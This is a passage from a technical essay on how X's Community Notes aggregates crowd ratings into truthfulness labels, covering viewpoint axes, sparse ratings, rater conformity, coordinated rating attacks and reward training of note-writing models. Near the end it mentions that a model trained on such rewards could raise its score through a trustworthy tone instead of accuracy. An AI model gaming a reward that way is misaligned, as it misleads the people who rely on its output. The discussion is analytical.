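0.3 + i_n − f_n2 = 0 for distrusting raters.

The two-axis model gives the note an intercept of 0.2 and a trust factor of 0.5. The intercept is still below 0.40, but the trust factor shows that trusting raters in both parties support the note. In the one-axis model, it looks like a mediocre note that nobody feels strongly about.

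The extra axis does change the score when trusting and distrusting raters are not equally common:

| Share of each party that trusts institutions | Intercept with one axis | Intercept with two axes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The note in the bottom row has the same votes as item B, with 80% support in each camp, and it passes with one axis. With two axes, it gets the same score as item A and fails, so adding an axis can remove notes that X would have published. The note in the top row is rated Not Helpful with one axis and stays undecided with two.

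To publish the note in all three cases, X would have to change its rule as well as its model. It could, for example, accept agreement between left and right among only the raters who trust institutions, but that would disregard everyone who distrusts institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos don't choose a rule, but they observe that requiring agreement on both axes would be stricter than the present rule, and requiring it on either would be more permissive.

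### Whose ratings shape the axes

The algorithm derives its axes from the ratings, and a small group of raters supplies most of those ratings. In the June data, the busiest 1% of raters cast 23.1% of all ratings and the busiest 10% cast 61.5%. If those raters are unusual, the divide the algorithm finds among them may not be the one that matters most to everyone else. Most notes (71.2%) also fell on the same side of the political axis as their author.

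Small languages have a different problem. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes were in Greek script. X had published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes, and the median Greek note had 19 ratings, about half the overall median. To separate the effect of language from the effect of the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into six bands by number of ratings. They then calculated what share of each language's notes X would have published if those notes had been distributed across the bands in the same proportions as all notes.

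| Script or language | Notes | Median ratings | Published | Published, adjusted for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.7% | 13.5% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.2% | 22.8% |

After the adjustment, Hindi was the only one of the ten language groups still below the overall rate. The Greek shortfall therefore seems to come from a lack of raters rather than from the bridging rule. The adjustment is rough because published notes attract further ratings, and because the researchers identified languages only by their characters, so most Spanish notes counted as Portuguese. Still, the result favours recruiting more raters over lowering the threshold for small languages. A lower threshold would be risky because a coordinated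 group is easiest to assemble in a small community.

### Which divides should a label have to bridge?

In June 2026, a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch of ballots in the Los Angeles mayoral race. People wrote roughly fifty notes to correct it. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* reports that none appeared because raters could not agree on verifiable facts. They may have split by party, by trust in election officials, or both. The rumour was false, but a developer who waited for the distrustful raters to agree would have had no label for it.

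Whether it is worth waiting for both groups to agree depends on how often the institution is right. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 statements, trusting raters accept them all, and distrustful raters accept 20% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. If 950 statements are true, requiring both groups to agree leaves 190 true and 5 false. The share of accepted statements that are true rises only from 95% to 97%, and the developer loses 760 true statements. If only 600 are true, as might happen early in a confusing event, the same requirement leaves 120 true and 40 false, and the share rises from 60% to 75%. This gain is much larger, but the developer still loses 480 of the 600 true statements.

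A developer can't determine from the ratings alone which of these situations applies, but can test this using claims that later events or primary records have settled. With enough of these claims, the developer could produce labels with and without a requirement to bridge the trust axis, and keep the requirement only if it removes enough errors to justify the labels lost. The same test would work for any other divide, such as age, region or nationality. If a developer instead bridges every divide in the data without testing, each new requirement gives one more group the power to withhold a label.

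X's staff currently choose the number of axes, and the ratings, most of which come from the busiest contributors, determine which disagreements those axes represent. Goyal and colleagues argue that raters with a better record should have more influence, because the task is to combine information, not to hold a vote. That is a good principle for truthfulness labels, but their method judges a rater's record by agreement with a consensus derived from the raters' own judgments after removing one political axis. Under that model, a contributor who rejects official sources could look like a poor judge of quality, while a model with two axes could place the same contributor in a group that shares a viewpoint. Where no event or record will settle the question, someone has to choose between those descriptions. The developer can at least publish the choice, as Gordon and colleagues propose for the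 composition of juries.

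## Items with too few ratings

Adding a second viewpoint axis makes a note's score less stable until the note has about 80 ratings, and most notes never get that many. In the first Birdwatch data, Wojcik and colleagues found that the median note had 4 ratings. After they dropped notes and raters with too few ratings, only 7,088 of the 15,368 notes remained.

A note can also stay at Needs More Ratings after hundreds of ratings because its raters disagree, and more ratings may not change its status.

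### How regularisation treats a thinly rated item

If only two people have rated a note and both liked it, the note may be excellent or the raters may be unusual. Regularisation, which penalises large fitted values, can keep the note's score low until more people have rated it.

To see this effect by itself, remove viewpoint effects and measure each rating by how far it exceeds what the model would expect from that rater for an average note. Call this excess r. The note's fitted score m is the value that minimises

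Σ (r − m)² + λm²,

where λ is the penalty. If n ratings have an average excess of 0.5, the minimum is at m = 0.5n / (n + λ). With an illustrative penalty of 2, this becomes

m = 0.5n / (n + 2).

The score is 0.25 after two ratings and 0.36 after five. It reaches 0.40, the threshold for display, at eight, and approaches 0.5 as ratings accumulate. A penalty of 2 has the same effect as adding two imaginary ratings with an excess of zero. This effect, which statisticians call shrinkage, keeps a new note's score near average until real ratings outweigh the imaginary ones.

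Wojcik and colleagues used a much weaker penalty of 0.15 for Birdwatch. If viewpoints are left out, a single rating with an excess of 0.5 would give a score of 0.5/1.15, or 0.43, which is above the threshold. That penalty mainly pushes the model to explain ratings by viewpoint, so other rules have to protect against small samples, such as the minimum of five ratings, which Xing and colleagues also list in their account of X's later algorithm.

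### Confidence bounds

Five ratings are still very few. If four out of five randomly chosen raters like a note, a standard 95% confidence interval for its support in the whole population runs from 38% to 96%. If 400 out of 500 like it, the interval is 76% to 83%.

X gets a similar range by refitting its model with extreme ratings from imaginary raters. In the example, suppose the model expects 0.3 from each rater for an average note, so a "Helpful" has an excess of 0.7 and a "Not Helpful" has an excess of −0.3. An average excess of 0.5 then means that 80% of the ratings are "Helpful". One extra rating moves the score a lot when there are few real ones:

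| Real ratings | Score | Score with an extra "Not Helpful" | Score with an extra "Helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

If the lowest of these scores has to reach 0.40, the note needs 15 ratings instead of eight. For a verdict of Not Helpful, the algorithm uses the highest score, according to *Community Notes by X*. A note that everybody rejects would fall to −0.10 after one rating, below the Not Helpful cutoff of −0.08, but with the extra "Helpful" rating included, it passes the cutoff only after five.

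A shortage of ratings does not count towards either verdict, so a developer should not treat an unresolved note as false or a post without a displayed note as true.

A score of 0.25 can come from two ratings with an average excess of 0.5 or from a hundred with an average excess of about 0.26, so the score alone does not show whether an item has too few ratings. A developer needs to store the number of ratings and the bounds along with the score.

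Even then, a wide range means uncertainty about the raters' support, which may have little to do with the evidence. DiResta points out that "No Consensus" sounds like a lack of evidence. But for the rumour about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles, county records contradicted it, the Associated Press had explained how its results feed worked, and a federal prosecutor had looked into it and found nothing.

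### How much stays unlabelled

Several groups have measured the share of notes on X that never reach a verdict, with similar results. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, analyzed all 671,358 public notes written between September 2024 and June 2025. They waited two weeks before the analysis because X usually locks a note's status after that time. Of the English notes, 88.06% still needed more ratings, and the share was above 74% in each of the 15 largest languages. Wu and colleagues found a share of 87.9% among about 30,000 notes on health.

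Counting by post gives a similar result. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had a note displayed. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated Helpful had broadly declined since May 2024.

It is less clear how many of these notes have too few ratings. Wu and colleagues write that unresolved notes never get enough votes, while Columbia Journalism Review attributes the backlog to disagreement among raters. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) allows for both explanations, because contributors concentrate on a small share of the content and many notes may get too few ratings or ratings from too narrow a group.

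*Fact-check?* (2026) offers some evidence that disagreement, more than a lack of ratings, leaves notes unresolved. It examined notes on posts that X users had asked to have verified. Among notes that called a post misleading, 91.6% had at least five ratings, and the median was 56. Among notes that defended a post, 82.1% did, and the median was 50. People probably ask about prominent posts, so these notes may have more ratings than most. But if other notes are at all similar, a minimum of five ratings explains only a small part of an unresolved rate of 88%.

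Notes that become Helpful often take many hours to do so. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that this took an average of 21.7 hours from the note's creation, with a median of 6.2 hours. In the health sample, the median time from the post to the first note was 10.4 hours, and the vote took another 7.2 hours. The Decoder cites averages of 26 and 65.7 hours from two other studies. The samples differ, and a few very slow notes can pull an average far above the median.

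Delay figures like these also leave out notes that never reach a verdict. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* timed only notes that did. If 88% of notes never reach a verdict, the median wait for all notes has no finite value.

A developer can wait longer for ratings than a reader of the post can, and has reason to, because X often withdraws notes it has displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them (10.0%) and later withdrew 13,202 of those (30.2%). Repeated checking may be part of the cause. Suppose a platform checks each note after five ratings and again after ten, and displays it if at least 80% of its ratings at either check are "Helpful". A note that only 60% of raters like would pass at least one check 36% of the time, but it would pass only 17% of the time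 if the platform checked only after ten ratings. However, a developer who waits may lose some data, because X removes deleted posts and notes from its public data.

Meta publishes about 6% of proposed notes, according to a September 2025 company update cited by The Decoder. That is somewhat below the 8.3% that Maldita.es found on X. Meta says it is still working out how to share its data, so outsiders cannot yet check its own figure as they can for X.

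### NewsGuard's count of election posts

NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, started from false claims instead of from notes. It had been tracking 27 false claims about the US midterm elections. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 NewsGuard reviewed 189 posts on X that matched its database of debunked claims. By the next day, 176 of them (93.1%) had no note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* quotes NewsGuard as saying that X failed to flag 93.1% of false claims, but the percentage refers to posts.

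The sample contains only claims that NewsGuard had already debunked, so the figure does not apply to false posts in general. Some of the posts may have received notes after 20 October, but delay cannot be the whole explanation. One post, which presented a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County, Texas, as proof of fraud, had gone more than seven months without a note. In an earlier NewsGuard study, 32% of 250 posts about the Israel-Hamas war had a note. Those posts had the most engagement in the war's first week, so the drop from 32% to 7% is not evidence of a trend.

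NewsGuard's count doesn't separate posts for which nobody wrote a note from posts whose notes failed to win agreement. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 74% concerns the second group. In a sample of 283 election posts that the center itself judged misleading, 209 had accurate notes that contributors had proposed but X did not display, according to ABC News' *Report says crowd-sourced fact checks on X fail to address flood* (2024). Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, replied that hundreds of notes on elections and politics had appeared on thousands of posts in the previous month.

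### Missing labels are not random

On X, the unresolved items are concentrated in the subjects where people disagree, so a developer who drops them is left with a dataset that is unrepresentative as well as smaller. Poynter (2024) found that, around the 2024 US election, the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and cause little argument. Another 41 notes were on spam about X changing its "like" button into a ballot box. Many checkable claims had no note, including some with millions of views.

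Difficult claims may also be harder to resolve, regardless of their politics. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) compared the reasons raters gave when judging the top note on a claim with how hard people thought the claim was to check. For harder claims, raters more often complained that the note missed key points, but they did not more often call it incorrect, biased or badly sourced. The effect was small and was the only clear one among several reasons tested, so it could be chance. If it is real, accurate notes on complicated claims fail partly because a short note cannot cover everything.

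Leaving out unresolved claims can give a model very few contested claims to train on. Suppose a developer collects 800 uncontested claims and 200 contested ones, and the raters resolve 30% of the uncontested claims but only 5% of the contested ones. The training set then has 240 uncontested claims and 10 contested ones, so the contested share has fallen from 20% to 4%.

Testing the model on resolved claims would hide the weakness. If it is right on 90% of uncontested claims and 55% of contested ones, which is barely better than chance, it will score about 89% on a test set with the same 4% share of contested claims. Its accuracy on the full collection would be only 83%.

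The developer could restore the original proportions by counting each resolved contested claim 20 times (1/0.05) and each resolved uncontested claim 3.3 times (1/0.3). But 10 examples would then represent 200 contested claims. Those 10 are also likely to be unusual, because they are the contested claims on which opponents agreed. For example, a label on the date of a bombing video may teach a model little about whether an election was fair.

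### Finding the most informative rater

The most direct remedy is to collect more ratings, especially from people whose answers would be most informative. Suppose three members of camp P have rated a note and all endorsed it. The note could resemble item A, which everyone in P endorses and everyone in camp Q rejects, or item B, which 80% of each camp endorses. If the two were equally likely before these ratings, the odds are now about 2 to 1 in favour of A.

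A fourth rater from P would probably say "Helpful" again, which would multiply those odds by only 1.25. There is about a 7% chance that the rater would say "Not Helpful", which would rule out A. A rater from Q has a 27% chance of saying "Helpful", which would also rule out A. If the rater from Q said "Not Helpful" instead, the odds for A would be multiplied by five. One rating from Q is therefore as informative as several more from P.

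Platforms mostly don't choose raters this way. Birdwatch had a "Needs Your Help" tab for posts whose notes had fewer than five ratings, but Wojcik and colleagues found that most ratings came from people who came across a note while using Twitter normally. Followers of a tweet's author were therefore much more likely to rate notes on it. Meta's rating feed puts notes on recent and viral posts first, and may give more prominence to notes that early raters agree are helpful. That should help popular notes get rated faster, but a note that divides its first raters may get fewer of the further ratings it needs.

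Choosing raters by viewpoint depends on estimating their viewpoints correctly. It can also bring in people who know little about the subject and would normally skip the note. If the developer stops collecting ratings as soon as a note passes, lucky runs of early ratings will produce bad labels, as in the example of checking after five ratings and again after ten. Giving informative raters more influence can instead reduce the number of ratings needed by 26% to 40%.

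### Reusing, weighting and withholding labels

A label can also cover other items that make the same claim. When Meta detects identical or nearly identical posts within an app, it asks contributors whether a note should also apply to the copies. This could help a lot when a few people repeat the same claims. The Decoder reports that five accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots in Southport, England, shared 1,060 posts at the height of the unrest, only one of which received a note.

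Reusing labels for matching posts introduces a new error, the false match. One post in NewsGuard's sample claimed that 30 people in San Diego had registered to vote illegally at mailbox addresses in a UPS store, and its note explained that the addresses belonged to homes in the same development. The same claim about another city would look almost identical, but the San Diego note would not refute it. Matches also stop being valid when the facts change, such as when Company X replaces Alice as chief executive. If the original label is wrong, reuse copies the error to every match, and a training set with 1,000 copies will count it 1,000 times unless the developer reduces their weight.

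The developer could also keep items with few ratings in the training set but give them less weight. For example, each item's training loss could be multiplied by n/(n + 2), where n is its number of ratings. An item with two ratings would then have a weight of 0.5, and one with 100 ratings would have a weight of 0.98. This keeps some information from items with few ratings, though it still favours claims that attract attention. A weight proportional to the number of ratings would favour those claims much more. In the sample from *Fact-check?*, notes that called a post misleading had a median of 56 ratings but a mean of 186, so a few notes had a very large share of the ratings.

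Weighting items by their number of ratings also does not distinguish certainty about the raters from certainty about the truth. If item A had 8,000 ratings from P and 2,000 from Q, the developer would know its support almost exactly but still not know whether it was true. Weighting by the estimated probability of truth addresses this, but it gives contested items the least weight, which brings back much of the original gap. It also gives too much weight to items on which many raters copied one source.

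The developer can instead abstain, either by leaving the item out or by training the model to say the matter is unresolved. Abstaining avoids inventing a verdict, but "unresolved" can mean that nobody has looked, the raters are split, or the evidence is mixed. If all three share one label, a model will learn to hedge about the Los Angeles rumour the same way it hedges about cranberry juice. A camp could then make the model hedge about a well-established fact just by refusing to agree. Separate labels for the three cases would prevent this, but the developer could not assign them from the ratings alone.

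### Predicting the missing ratings

The last remedy is to estimate the missing ratings. Matrix factorisation can already do this for a note that has some ratings, since it can predict a rating for every empty cell in the table. A model that also reads the text can do it for a note that nobody has rated.

Such predictions can make a label look better supported than it is. In the shrinkage example, five real ratings with an average excess of 0.5 gave a score of 0.36. If the developer adds 95 predicted ratings with the same average and treats them as real, the score rises to 0.49 and even the lower bound passes the threshold, although nobody has checked anything new. The developer should therefore leave predicted ratings out of the count that sets the bounds, and use them to decide which items to send to real raters.

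De and colleagues use predicted ratings differently, to help produce Supernotes, AI-written notes that combine several existing notes on the same post. A language model writes many candidates based on the post and its proposed notes. A second model, trained on millions of past Community Notes ratings, predicts how each member of a simulated jury would rate each candidate. The system applies the Community Notes algorithm to the predicted ratings, so a candidate scores well only if it appeals to jurors with different viewpoints. The system also checks candidates against principles of good fact-checking before it selects the best one.

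In an experiment with 100 posts, De and colleagues asked participants to compare each Supernote with the best existing note. They chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time and rated it significantly more helpful. They also rated it higher for quality, clarity, coverage, context and tone. In a follow-up experiment, Supernotes were significantly more helpful than summaries a language model wrote without the jury's selection, so the gain did not come only from fluent writing.

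These results suggest that some notes stay unresolved because of how they were written. The experiment does not show how many Supernotes would pass on X, because participants compared notes rather than voting on them as contributors. Selecting the best of many candidates also tends to favour those whose ratings the model has overestimated, so the simulated jury's approval will usually be too high.

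Another problem for truthfulness labels is that the simulated jury will also approve a mistake that the real raters share. A candidate may also win support by leaving out the disputed point, which leaves the developer with a label for a milder claim. Better wording helps only if raters object to the wording. The notes on the Los Angeles rumour would have given a Supernote plenty of material, but raters who reject the election records themselves would probably reject any accurate summary of them.

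## Raters who conform or coordinate

The methods so far mostly assume that raters report what they think of the item. But a rater who wants to keep good standing on a platform may instead report the answer that seems likely to win. A group that wants a particular label may also agree to vote for it.

### What a reward for matching does

Take the earlier group of 101 independent raters, each right 60% of the time, whose majority is right about 98% of the time. If a platform starts rewarding raters who match the final label, some may stop checking claims and report the answer they expect to win. Suppose these conformists all expect the same answer, which is also right 60% of the time. Every rater is as accurate as before, but the majority is not:

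| Conformists among the 101 raters | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 30 | 61% |

The reward also favours conformists over independent raters. With 30 conformists and 71 independent raters, each conformist matches the final label on about 99% of claims, while an independent rater matches it on about 52%. If the platform removed everyone who matched less than two-thirds of the time, it would lose all the independent raters and keep only the conformists, who all give the same opinion.

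Peer prediction tries to avoid this problem by rewarding something other than simple agreement. Community Notes, however, introduced a score called Rating Impact in September 2022. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it does not. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes, and writers can lose that ability if three of their five latest notes end up Not Helpful.

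Alimohammadi and colleagues model a contributor who wants to be honest but also wants to match the result. The contributor's best report is a compromise:

report = w × own opinion + (1 − w) × expected result,

where w is between 0 and 1. If w is 1 for everyone, the bridging model recovers each note's true helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If w is lower, the fitted score of at least one note settles on a wrong value, and more ratings do not correct it.

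Conformity also makes the smaller camp look smaller than it is. On average, a rater whose true viewpoint is f appears at wf + (1 − w)c, where w is the weight on the rater's own viewpoint and c is the average viewpoint of all raters. With c = 0.2 and w = 0.5, a rater at −0.1 appears at 0.05, on the majority's side.

### The September 2022 change

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for this effect by refitting the Community Notes model every week on the public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and comparing the periods before and after 1 October 2022. "Minority" raters here are those on the less populated side of the viewpoint axis, whatever their demographic group.

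| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Minority raters' average distance from zero on the axis | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating (1,202 users) | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Posts whose first note became Helpful, controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts whose first note became Helpful, other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The correlation uses ratings from August to December 2022 by people active both before and after the change. It measures how well the product of the rater's and note's viewpoint factors predicts the rating. A fall means that people's ratings depended less on whether a note suited their side, as would happen if raters conformed.

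Minority raters also seem to have moved away from controversial topics. Among 1,052 established contributors, the share of minority raters' ratings that went to such topics fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters' share over the next 12 weeks. Their total number of ratings did not fall.

But a lot else changed in those months. Twitter expanded the programme in September, ahead of the US midterm elections, and launched it to all US users in October. Alimohammadi and colleagues note that the definition of helpfulness was relaxed around the same time. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company at the end of October.

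The study deals best with the arrival of new raters. Between October and January, the minority share fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among established raters, but only from 50.3% to 49.5% among newcomers, so newcomers joining the majority don't fully explain the decline. With a later version of X's code, however, the share among established raters fell by 3.0 percentage points instead of 6.6.

Newcomers are also a poor control group because the new rule applied to them too. If they conformed from their first day, their positions would not shift later. The model estimates each rater's viewpoint from the whole table of ratings, so an influx of newcomers can change the estimated positions of established raters who rate exactly as before.

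The fall in correlation has a similar weakness, because the same 1,202 users were rating different notes after the change. The average note was closer to neutral by then, and viewpoint predicts ratings less well when notes are less divisive. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest that writers were conforming too, but the wider launch could also have brought in notes on milder subjects.

The relaxed standard could explain much of the gap between topics. In the earlier example, a note with a viewpoint factor of 0.5 could not have an intercept above 0.2. Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to, for example, 0.35 would publish more uncontested notes but no notes with that viewpoint factor. The division into topics is also questionable. It classifies the football rivalry between Messi and Ronaldo as controversial but climate as uncontroversial, although Andreou and Sirivianos found climate notes among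 the most politically polarised. Two language models used as alternative classifiers produced a similar overall pattern, but each agreed with the main classifier on only about 11% of the notes they had in common.

The comparison between minority and majority raters in the same weeks is more convincing, because it removes the effect of anything that influenced both sides equally, but an election and a change of owner probably did not. The study makes conformity plausible but cannot separate its effect from those of the other changes. If Twitter had introduced the score for a random half of contributors first, these effects would have been much easier to separate.

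### Two ways to weight raters

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving raters influence for being predictable instead of for matching the result. They first fit the usual model and calculate each residual, the part of a rating that the model does not explain:

e_un = r_un − μ − i_u − i_n − f_u × f_n.

The average of a rater's squared residuals is σ_u². The model is then refit with each rater's squared errors multiplied by 1/σ_u², so a rater with σ_u² = 0.05 gets twice the weight of one with 0.10. A rater who always disagrees with the majority in the same way can keep full influence, because the viewpoint term explains the disagreement and leaves a small residual.

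Goyal and colleagues object that this can reward the wrong kind of consistency. A partisan who rates every note by which side it helps is easy to predict, as is someone who calls everything helpful. Their alternative gives each rater a quality sensitivity, ρ_u, which measures how strongly the rater responds to a note's quality:

r_un = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n.

The ordinary model is the special case in which ρ_u is 1 for everyone. To estimate ρ_u, the method removes the rater's leniency and viewpoint from each rating, leaving d_un = r_un − μ − i_u − f_u × f_n. It then checks how closely these remainders follow the notes' scores:

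ρ_u = (Σ d_un × i_n + λ) / (Σ i_n² + λ),

with negative values set to zero. The penalty λ keeps a rater with little history near 1. The note's score is in turn a weighted combination of the remainders, with ρ_u as the weight, and the method alternates between the two calculations.

Suppose note scores have mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. A pure partisan ignores quality, so d_un is always zero and the residual is −i_n, which gives σ_u² = 0.04. A careful rater responds fully to quality but with random error of standard deviation 0.4, so σ_u² = 0.16. Inverse-variance weighting therefore gives the partisan four times the careful rater's weight. With the penalty Goyal and colleagues used, which works out to about 2.2, the partisan's ρ_u is 0.35 after 100 notes and 0.05 after 1,000, while the careful rater's stays around 1.

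Real ratings support the objection. In the data from before the 2024 US election, Goyal and colleagues found that a weight based on inverse variance rose sharply with how extreme a rater's viewpoint was. Their weight also adjusted for how unpredictable each note was, unlike the one Alimohammadi and colleagues use. Quality sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with extremity (−0.075).

Quality sensitivity has the opposite weakness: it ignores random error. Two raters can both have a ρ_u of 1 even if one is far noisier than the other. If the model is right, the most precise method would use both measures, weighting each remainder by ρ_u/σ_u².

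### How well the repairs performed

The two teams tested their methods on different kinds of data:

| Method | Data | Result compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance | Real ratings, July 2023 to June 2024 | Error in predicting the next week's ratings: 5.7% lower on average, median 28.0% lower |
| Quality sensitivity | Real ratings, May to October 2024 | Squared error on hidden ratings 2.6% lower |
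| Quality sensitivity | Real ratings of notes from October 2024 | 26% to 40% fewer ratings needed for the same stability |
| Quality sensitivity | Semi-synthetic: real ratings with hostile ones added | Squared shift in targeted notes' scores 8% to 39% smaller |
| Quality sensitivity | Synthetic ratings with known note quality | Squared error in scores 6% lower with no bad raters, 37% lower when half were bad |

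For inverse variance, the median error fell much more than the average, so small errors must have shrunk proportionally more than large ones. This could mean that the method mostly improved predictions for people who were already predictable. Alimohammadi and colleagues also prove that their weights give the most precise scores of any weights in the same model, but the proof assumes honest ratings. They leave open whether the new rule would make raters more honest.

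Quality sensitivity seems to be a lasting trait. When Goyal and colleagues split each rater's real ratings into random halves, the sensitivity estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.41 for raters with at least 20 ratings and 0.89 for those with at least 500. Sensitivity changes most raters' influence only modestly. The median rater has 1.01 times the ordinary weight, while the lowest 1% have less than half that ordinary weight.

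The 26% to 40% figure is for notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, so it may not apply to notes that attract few ratings. It also measures stability, not accuracy. As Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, a model could do well on this test by settling quickly on a wrong answer.

Their synthetic test avoids that problem because they set each note's true quality. But they also generated the ratings from their own model, with ρ_u at 1 for good raters and 0 for bad ones. A method should do well on data that fit its assumptions, so this result shows that the calculation works but doesn't show that real raters behave this way.

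Goyal and colleagues have the better case so far, mainly because real data support their objection to inverse variance. But their method still judges raters against a consensus, so a contributor who can guess which notes will score well could gain influence by rating to match. Alimohammadi and colleagues want to remove that incentive. An expert who spots a flaw that everyone else misses would also lose influence at first. Goyal and colleagues expect the expert to regain it as others learn of the flaw and rate differently, but on some subjects that may never happen.

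### How much damage a small group can do

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful. Their main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, with the ratings spread as unevenly as on X.

The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In a small test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With realistic gaps in the ratings, it left roughly 30% to 40% of them unpublished in the mildest conditions, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in how lenient they were. When notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published notes fell short of the true standard for publication.

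Truong and colleagues then added bad raters who marked down helpful notes. When these raters acted separately against all helpful notes, the system published only unhelpful notes once bad raters made up about 12% of the pool. When they targeted only notes that leaned one way, about 20% was enough to block all the helpful notes on that side, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. If honest raters were also polarised or chose notes by side, as few as 5% bad raters could block 90% of the targeted notes.

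The filter that removes unreliable raters worked when there were few bad raters, but failed at about the same point as the rest of the system. By then, the bad raters had changed the provisional result enough to look accurate. The same thing happened under Dawid and Skene's method with the three raters who followed one bad source.

These thresholds are only rough guides to the risk on X. The simulated bad raters knew exactly which notes deserved publication, and real ones would not. An "unhelpful" note can also be one that falls just below the helpfulness threshold. With no bad raters, the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published. With 25% coordinated bad raters, the published notes on the targeted side were 55% less helpful. In a sample of vaccine notes from X, 97% were entirely accurate, which suggests that X was far from this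 kind of breakdown on that subject.

A group's share of accounts can also understate its influence, because a few people supply many of the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran the algorithm on real ratings from 2021 to 2025 with different sets of raters. A few dozen very active users often determined whether a note appeared. The study does not claim that those users were dishonest, but it shows that a small number of people can change a label.

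### Defences

Truong and colleagues found that the system was hardest to disrupt when people rated notes from both sides, so they recommend encouraging this. They also suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of notes published on one side. In their simulation, coordinated raters cut that share from about 20% to about 1%. The platform would need an independent way to tell which side a note favours, because the algorithm's estimates become less accurate during an attack.

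A platform could also change who has influence. Truong and colleagues suggest a filter aimed at raters who undervalue published notes. Goyal and colleagues' method would reduce the damage too, but in their largest simulated attack it removed only 31% of the squared shift in targeted scores. They propose giving recent behaviour more weight, so that a good record from years ago counts for less. The platform could also start new raters near zero influence and let them earn more, though this would slow decisions.

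A developer who recruits raters can assign items at random, which is a simpler defence that an open platform lacks. Suppose a pool of 10,000 raters includes a coordinated group of 100. If people choose what to rate, all 100 can pick the same item and outnumber 40 honest raters. If the developer instead assigns 40 raters to each item at random, an average of 0.4 of them will come from the group. The developer can also mix in items with known answers and base payment on the answers to those, so nobody gains by guessing what others will say.

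### Predicting ratings is not the same as finding the truth

Both teams report that their methods predict ratings better than the ordinary model does. This is useful evidence about how raters behave, but little evidence of whether the labels are true. If every rater believes that humans typically use 10% of their brains, a model can predict all their ratings of that claim perfectly and still give it the wrong label. Conformity can improve prediction, since people who all follow the expected result are easier to predict than people who check for themselves. Goyal and colleagues point out that predicting future ratings is not the system's goal.

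A better test would again use claims that later events or primary records have settled, and would run both methods on ratings collected before the answer was known. The methods should be compared on the claims where they disagree, because with only two possible labels, exactly one method is right about each. If one method is right on 120 of 200 disagreements, the chance of a result at least that uneven would be less than 1% if the methods were equally good. For 30 of 50, the chance would be about 20%, so a small test would not decide the matter. The sample should include both contested political claims and myths that both camps believe, because raters make different errors on each.

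This test would still use ratings that people gave under X's existing rules. To learn how the repairs affect honesty, a researcher would need to assign raters at random to one rule or the other, explain how they could gain influence under it, and measure the accuracy of the resulting labels on settled claims. Without that experiment, a developer might choose a method that works best on old ratings but less well once raters know how it scores them.

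## What a model learns from aggregated labels

Once a developer uses labels as rewards, the model in training writes the next batch of items and learns to write more of whatever scored well. An aggregation rule that works on notes written by people may therefore work less well on notes from a model trained to score well under that rule. If raters reward both accuracy and a trustworthy tone, a model can raise its score by improving either.

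### Community feedback as a reward

Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training note-writing models on Community Notes ratings in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Three of them were on X's Community Notes staff. Ordinary training from human feedback often relies on simple comparisons by a small group of paid raters, whereas RLCF would use the whole community's ratings.

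The developer first trains a reward model to predict how different kinds of user would rate a draft, as the simulated juries behind Supernotes do. The bridging calculation then converts the predicted ratings into the draft's expected note intercept, which is used as the reward. In the two-camp example, μ is 0.3 and the camps' viewpoints are +1 and −1. If a draft's predicted average rating is 0.9 from camp P and 0.6 from camp Q, its expected intercept is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

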